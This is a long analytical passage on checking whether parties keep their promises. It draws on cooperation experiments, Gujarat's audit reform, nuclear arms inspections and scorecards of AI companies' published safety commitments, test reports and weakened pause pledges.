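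Lenient rules can also be exploited. A partner who defects every second round never triggers a rule that responds only to two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a player could have earned slightly more than anyone did by defecting in the first round and behaving leniently afterwards, but they found no sign that people played this way. A company that had months to study an inspector's rules might well find such a weakness. The experiment seems solid. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and marks that attempt successful.

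### When only one side sees the evidence

Green and Porter's cartel held together because every member saw the same price. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how much a shared signal matters. Their 206 subjects at New York University played a repeated game in pairs. The expected payoff per round was 42.2 points each if both players cooperated and 19.8 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector's expected payoff was 50.2 and the cooperator's was 11.8. Each pairing had a 90% chance of continuing after every round.

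One group of subjects saw exactly what their partner did. In a second group, both players saw the same two signals, one for each player's move, and each signal was wrong 10% of the time. In the third group, the signals were just as noisy, but each player saw only the one about their partner's move. This private version should be the hardest, because retaliation for a false signal looks like unprovoked defection to a partner who never saw that signal.

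In the last four pairings, subjects cooperated 46% of the time when they saw moves perfectly, 58% when they shared noisy signals and 46% when the noisy signals were private. Cooperation was significantly higher with shared noisy signals than with perfect information. It was not measurably lower with private signals than with perfect information, and the 12-point gap between private and shared signals was not statistically significant. Subjects had again adapted their strategies. The common cooperative ones punished a first defection when moves were perfectly visible, but tolerated one bad signal when signals were noisy. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage that noise does.

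These results do not support the claim that poor monitoring destroys cooperation. People tolerated false alarms better than a strict trigger strategy would, and they cooperated even without a common signal. But the monitoring in both experiments was poor only by textbook standards. In the version with shared signals, cheating raised an alarm 91% of the time, counting a bad signal about either player as an alarm. By the formula for false alarms in the previous section, a rate of about 30% would have been enough to deter cheating. The experiments mostly tested whether people overreact to false alarms, whereas the main worry about AI commitments is that violations will raise no alarm.

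Other studies that Aoyagi and colleagues review bear more directly on that worry. Duffy and Ochs (2009) had people change partners every round within a small group. Each player saw what the current partner did but nothing of what happened in other pairs, so a cheat could move on to someone who knew nothing about it. Cooperation was possible in theory, but the subjects could not sustain it. Later experiments of the same kind found that it survived only in very small groups. Two other studies found that people cooperated less as signals became noisier. Outside the laboratory, Harrington and Skrzypacz found that cartels selling citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share their sales figures with each other, apparently because the firms did not think patience was enough to sustain cooperation.

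The stakes were small. Cheating on a cooperative partner gained a player about seven cents a round in both experiments, and subjects earned $22 to $33 on average. Nobody could win so much by cheating that their partner's future cooperation no longer mattered. The subjects also chose only between two moves and exchanged no messages, so neither experiment tested whether a non-binding promise makes people more likely to cooperate.

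### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Monitoring also depends on whether the person reporting has a reason to be honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, then sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose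 its certificate.

Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

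- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

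Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise checks at plants still under the old rules. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

### What the repeat checks found

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant across all pollutants. For fine particles in chimney gas, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of it. Repeat checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good.

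The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of plants just inside the particle limit, but the repeat checks found only 14% there.

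About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). For organic waste in water, this would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30 and an average reading of 191. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

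Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading exceeded the limit by less than half. Plants responded to the penalties they expected, so more honest reports changed behaviour only among the worst polluters, whom the regulator was likely to punish.

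Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. The readings that auditors reported jumped when the researchers began paying them for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but that comparison is not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people making the repeat checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

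### How far the Gujarat result extends to AI

The conflict of interest is the finding that applies most readily to AI audits, because an auditor in any industry has a reason to please a client it depends on for its next contract. The Gujarat experiment also shows that formal qualifications and a threat of disqualification may do little if nobody repeats the auditor's work.

Repeating an audit is harder in AI. Two teams with the same equipment can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days apart and expect roughly the same answer. A second team could check some AI claims in a similar way, by recounting a company's chips or rerunning a hacking test on a saved copy of a model. But no instrument measures whether a company's controls work "as intended", as the White House accord puts it. Without an agreed measurement to compare reports against, nobody can pay auditors for accuracy, and false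 reports would be harder to find than they were in Gujarat.

The markets also differ in size. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the sample, so a plant could not know which one it would get. Only six companies signed the accord. If only a few auditors can do the work, random assignment gives less protection, because each will expect to meet the same developer again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it surely would at an AI developer. But that also gives the two sides more time to grow close.

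Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or disconnect its water and electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Even so, roughly 30% of the sampled plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that the dirtiest were among them. A company with something to hide could avoid a voluntary audit at even less risk. The European Commission comes closest to having the Gujarat regulator's powers. Two rival states have no authority above them to assign an inspector at random, pay them from a common fund and punish whoever failed the check, so the states would have to agree on each of those steps.

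## What the arms control record shows about checking states

Not all arms treaties provide for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. Members share information voluntarily and, according to a 2024 set of case studies of security agreements, handle suspected violations through consultation. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant and Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but no inspector could go and check. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after scientists who had worked in it began defecting in 1989.

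### Counting warheads

Treaties on nuclear missiles went much further. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and each let in the other's inspectors. START I, which took effect in 1994, cut their long-range weapons. American inspectors maintained a permanent presence at the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built its mobile missiles. A fence surrounded the plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through a single gate with scales and other measuring devices.

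New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Its checks were lighter than before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites had time to observe it.

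Checking under New START began with declarations. Twice a year, each side told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had, where they were, and how many warheads were on the deployed missiles at each base. Every missile and bomber had a serial number, so inspectors could check it against the list. Between declarations, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. By the time of the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), the two governments had exchanged more than 2,300 of these notifications.

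Each side then used inspections to check the lists. Each could make 18 a year at short notice, and in 2011 each made all 18. Ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons. At the bases, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

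Each side used satellites to look for anything the other had not declared, but satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. The ten missiles inspected each year were also a small sample. If one deployed missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, inspectors choosing at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one in a year. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%. These inspections could therefore expose large-scale cheating fairly soon, but a small violation might go unnoticed for years.

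The negotiators also wrote the limits to fit what inspectors could count. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft. The treaty did not limit stored warheads.

### New START without its inspectors

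Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, 2026). In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. Moscow's reason, according to the Russian state news agency TASS in *End of Russia-US nuclear accords* (2026), was that Washington wanted to restart inspections on terms that favoured the American side. President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications.

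The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and stopped sending its own data and notifications in return. The U.S. State Department (2023) described these countermeasures as reversible and offered to lift them if Russia complied again. They resemble the temporary punishment in Green and Porter's cartel model, except that Russia did not return to compliance.

Both governments said they would still keep to the limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did nothing on a large scale above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to 1,550 warheads at its last declaration, and the department thought it might have gone over by a small number for parts of the year. The department could not settle the matter without declarations, notifications or inspections, and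 it added that even the full set of checks would have left some uncertainty. American intelligence alone was evidently good enough to rule out a large violation, so without inspectors the country mainly lost its ability to judge a small one.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Washington gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and asked for a new treaty. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, objected mostly that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join any talks. Better inspections would not have answered these objections. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control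 Negotiations* (2024) similarly suggests asking why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

Days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In public, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promised only that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals.

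Lavrov's promise depends on a fact about American warheads that Russian inspectors can no longer check. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), warned that each side might load hundreds more warheads onto its missiles out of fear that the other already was. That could happen even if both preferred to keep the limits.

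### What nuclear safeguards missed and caught

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s, its inspectors looked mainly at the material and sites that states had declared. In Iraq, they regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in secret, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme within months. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons. Even under these wider powers, Iraq kept most of its biological weapons programme hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

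The IAEA did better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste, and the mix of isotopes showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

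Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration in less than a year, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty partly fits this description. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it withdrew only in 2019. With North Korea, the problem was more that nobody had a safe way to force it to comply. As with the factories in Gujarat, detection deters a state only if it expects a penalty.

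The two cases led the IAEA to change its rules. In 1992 its board affirmed the agency's right to demand inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states that adopt it to declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and to admit inspectors to more places at short notice. But adoption is voluntary, and a chapter of *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, still discussed how to get more states to adopt the protocol.

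### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After the United States invaded in 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had no such weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections by the transparency-security trade-off. Any search thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown Saddam Hussein's enemies how to reach him. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections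 would expose him.

As discussed earlier, a developer's silence is evidence against it if it could have proved its safeguards with little effort or risk. Iraq had no such easy way to prove that it had disarmed, so its refusals to cooperate were much weaker evidence of guilt than the US government thought.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build new weapons. The other watches it and can respond with war or an arms build-up. Both would gain from a deal, because arming and fighting waste resources. To deter cheating, the watching state must be likely enough to notice it:

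d·[s + p(1−s)]·S ≥ d·s·G − k

As before, d is the discount factor and p the detection probability. The chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period is s, and k is what the attempt costs. S is what the deal saves the two states together, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if caught. (The first s on the left is there because a successful attempt also reveals itself.)

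Suppose the dispute is worth 10 in total, and war would leave the watching state with 6.5 and the other state with 2.5. A deal then saves 1, so S=1. If the new weapons would raise the other state's 2.5 to 8.5, G=6. With d=0.9, s=0.1 and k=0.1, p must be at least 0.43. The states can therefore make a deal without inspectors if satellites and spies would detect half of all attempts, but they need inspectors if only a fifth would be detected.

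But inspectors may learn things that would help their own state in a war, and if these help enough, that state will do better to attack than to keep the deal. In this example, the deal collapses if inspections raise the inspecting state's expected result from war from 6.5 to more than about 7.0. If every inspection good enough to deter cheating would also raise it that far, the two states go without a deal.

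In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach a deal, however tempting the new weapon, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value. They could allow more inspections until the watching state was almost certain to detect an attempt to acquire the weapon before it succeeded. In the earlier case, a large enough prize made cheating worthwhile even when detection was certain, because the cheater collected its gain before anyone could react. The model leaves out false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate would not change their results qualitatively.

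They test the theory on seven negotiations:

| Negotiation | Could rivals check without inspectors? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces, 1920s and 1930s | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Freeze on US and Soviet nuclear arms, 1964 | No | Both sides feared so | No agreement |
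| SALT I, agreed in 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Treaty without inspections |
| INF, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| INF, 1985–87 | No | Less, after a redesign | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No deal, then war |

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and seeing the shortages would have given it reason to doubt that guarantee.

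The INF talks show that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of any other. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

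The evidence for the theory is good but not conclusive. Coe and Vaynman draw on internal documents in which officials weigh this trade-off, which is stronger evidence than motives inferred from results. But Soviet politics changed a great deal between the two rounds of INF talks, and a new leadership that wanted a treaty had its own reasons to find inspections less threatening. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending a solution to the trade-off would have saved.

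Their theory also predicts where inspections will be hardest. A weapon that is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods needs more intrusive searches, which do more harm where the state keeps other secrets at the same sites. A ban on producing bomb material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly, while a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem in principle, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's agents gave Iraq good reason to distrust inspectors.

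### The treaties that nobody signed

If states sign mainly the treaties they can check, those treaties are a biased sample, and their success is weak evidence of what inspections would achieve in a harder case. The counting rule for bombers shows that negotiators also choose terms they can check. The contrast between the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty is weak evidence too, because the weapons, the decade and the leaders all differed. Violations are also harder to find without inspections, so treaties without inspectors may look better than they are.

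Comparisons within one country or treaty are less affected by these problems. In Iraq, inspectors with wider powers soon found what the same agency had missed for years. In New START, the limits and the parties stayed the same while the checks stopped, and the United States could no longer judge small changes. These cases are fairly strong evidence that inspections give states information they would not otherwise have.

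The arms control record offers only weak evidence that states cheat when inspections stop. The United States detected no large Russian violation in 2023 or 2024, although Russia knew that the United States was still watching by satellite. The Soviet biological programme is the clearest case of a state exploiting a treaty that nobody could check, but it is only one case.

### From nuclear material to chips

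Two papers examine which nuclear verification methods could carry over to AI. In the earlier one, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggested that verifiers in both fields would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, contend with well-resourced adversaries and track goods with both civilian and military uses across whole countries. He expected states to be less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, but thought this might change as the risks became more pressing. The agreement between Trump and Xi in September 2026 suggests that AI security has become a higher priority, though neither leader has offered to admit inspectors.

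Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an equivalent of each for AI models or chips. She judged how hard each would be technically, whether it needed several states to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could exist. She discusses three in detail:

- **Public information.** The IAEA's software collects news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts then check the entries by hand. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anybody's permission.
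- **Voluntary reports.** Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers could similarly report incidents, the results of tests in which experts attack a model, or their use of compute. She rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on the companies' willingness.
- **Inventories.** Nuclear plants give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, which the agency compares with its own measurements. A data centre could list its chips and other hardware in confidence. She rates this as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

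Krawec's ratings are judgements rather than trial results. The tool rated easiest to set up gathers only public information, and the one rated most revealing about compliance needs an authority that does not exist. Even a full inventory would cover only the chips that a company declared, and in Iraq the problem was what the government had not declared. Krawec therefore wants verifiers to compare information from several sources, as the IAEA did when it caught North Korea.

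*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can detect harmful results from an AI system in advance. AI's reliance on physical hardware partly addresses this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and considers ways to track their location. Designs for checking what the chips compute are more ambitious and less mature than location tracking.

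Speed may be a bigger problem than measurement. A state that breaks a nuclear agreement usually needs months or years to benefit from the violation, which gives others time to respond. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks that for some important changes in AI the time could conceivably be hours or less, although the most dangerous activities may take months. Nobody knows yet which estimate is right, but if it is the shorter one, even a system that detects every violation might do so too late for others to respond.

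By these measures, AI looks more like the military aircraft of the 1920s and 1930s than like missiles. The same data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and it may hold trade secrets and government work that its owner would not want a rival's inspectors to see. The great powers never agreed on limits for aircraft. They did inspect German aviation and ground forces after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the inspections worked, but Germany had to let the inspectors in because it had lost the war.

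## How AI companies' published commitments compare with their conduct

AI companies can refuse to let outsiders check whether they keep their voluntary safety promises, so researchers have mostly compared the promises with what the companies publish. This method works much better for promises to publish something than for promises about conduct that outsiders cannot see, which include most of the important ones.

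### Scores for the White House promises

The fullest comparison covers the White House commitments that 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the wording of the original text. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, so press reports and leaks did not count.

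The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first also scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case a high score may be weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

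| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Have testers attack models across all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
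| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Every company also earned the point for joining a forum just by belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the average cannot exceed 20.8% with 11 companies on zero and none on full marks.) Rewards for outsiders who report flaws were the next weakest, with an average of 34% and eight companies on zero. The second result is more damaging because a company can guard its weights well without saying so, but a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so a company that hasn't announced one probably doesn't offer one.

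The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies made no models that produce either, but they mostly still got the points. The overall average falls to about 47% if this commitment is excluded.

The commitments' vague wording also raised the companies' scores. The companies had promised to "protect children" without saying how, so Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against that goal. Meta earned that point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

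### What a zero can mean

A zero on this scorecard means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. OpenAI, for example, scored zero for detecting insider threats, but it may have had a good programme that it never described. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on all of them.

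The scores can also be too high. A company that wrote an excellent security policy and then ignored it would still earn the points, because the researchers could read the policy but not observe whether anyone followed it. For hidden safeguards, the scores measure documentation. They are evidence about conduct only to the extent that companies with poor safeguards are less willing or able to write such documents.

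Companies have a fair reason to say little about how they protect their model weights, since full disclosure could weaken that protection, as Wang and colleagues accept. But at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the companies that said nothing could probably have disclosed as much without making their weights easier to steal.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

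The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy for measuring and responding to severe risks.

Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to meet at least one part of their commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 published policies among 20 signatories, four of which had joined after the summit. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing rules without setting out how it would manage severe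 risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

Ten months after the deadline, two in five signatories had not clearly done the one thing that anyone could check using public information. Some of them were hardly building frontier models, which makes the omission less dangerous, but they had not publicly asked for an exemption on those grounds when they signed.

Counting documents does little to verify the other main Seoul promise, to hold back models that exceed a company's risk thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the July edition of a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, examined the frameworks' contents. Its reviewers found that companies rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders may be unable to tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's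 Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

### What test reports leave out

Some researchers measure how much a developer discloses, whether or not it promised to. The best-known scorecard of this kind, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, uses 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model's properties and its use in society. Wang and colleagues based their method on the index's 2023 edition. They note that such scorecards almost always find wide differences between companies, and that all of them are limited by the same lack of information about what happens inside the companies.

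*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the narrower question of whether an expert could judge a company's safety tests from the company's own report of them. It compares three reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

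The Gemini report at least partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, and the Claude report met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory knowledge and 8 of 22 for another. The best practices from all three reports combined met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully.

No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example of a test question or fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance. The missing description matters because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. No report specified a result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

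Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude about danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and may have matched them on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

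OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The newer model was evidently better at virology, and the easier version was probably too easy to show it. OpenAI was not being deceptive, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. SecureBio could show the difference between the models because it was able to test both itself, which outsiders cannot do when a company withholds a model from them.

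When a company left out a detail for security reasons, Reed and colleagues counted it as reported if a third party vouched for it. This is a sensible way to balance transparency and security, provided that the third party is independent and has actually checked the detail.

### Grades from a panel of experts

For its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

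Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute used press reports and court cases as well as the companies' own documents, so it could sometimes compare the companies' statements with their conduct, most clearly on whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details of theirs. The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had track records inconsistent with their policies. They criticised Meta most, because it had enforced an agreement forbidding a former employee to criticise it.

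Evidence of this kind can contradict a company's account, but it reaches the public only when someone speaks out or sues. For everything else, the institute concedes that it "must assume official reports are truthful". It did not try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little. Four of the nine companies did not reply to the institute's 35-question survey.

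A company can lose marks by answering frankly. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing had finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. The reviewers reasonably criticised this timing, but a rival that did the same thing without disclosing it would have escaped the criticism.

The grades also mix conduct with opinion. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, which include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. A company could lose credit on both without breaking any promise. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models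 that anyone can download and change. That may excuse some of its marks, but it does not explain why the company still had no safety framework more than two years after promising one in Seoul.

### Promises that companies rewrote

All these scorecards measure companies against their published commitments, which the companies have been changing. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned a pledge to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

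Anthropic's revision drew the most criticism. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under version 3.0, the company commits only to considering a pause, and the decision depends partly on competitors. There is a respectable argument for Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone. If the more careful developers stop and others continue, the public faces the same dangerous models, built by people who take fewer precautions.

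The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. It names an officer responsible for the policy and provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Outsiders can check some of this more easily than they could have checked whether Anthropic kept its promise to pause. But that promise, which Anthropic dropped, would have required the greatest sacrifice from the company. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse it.

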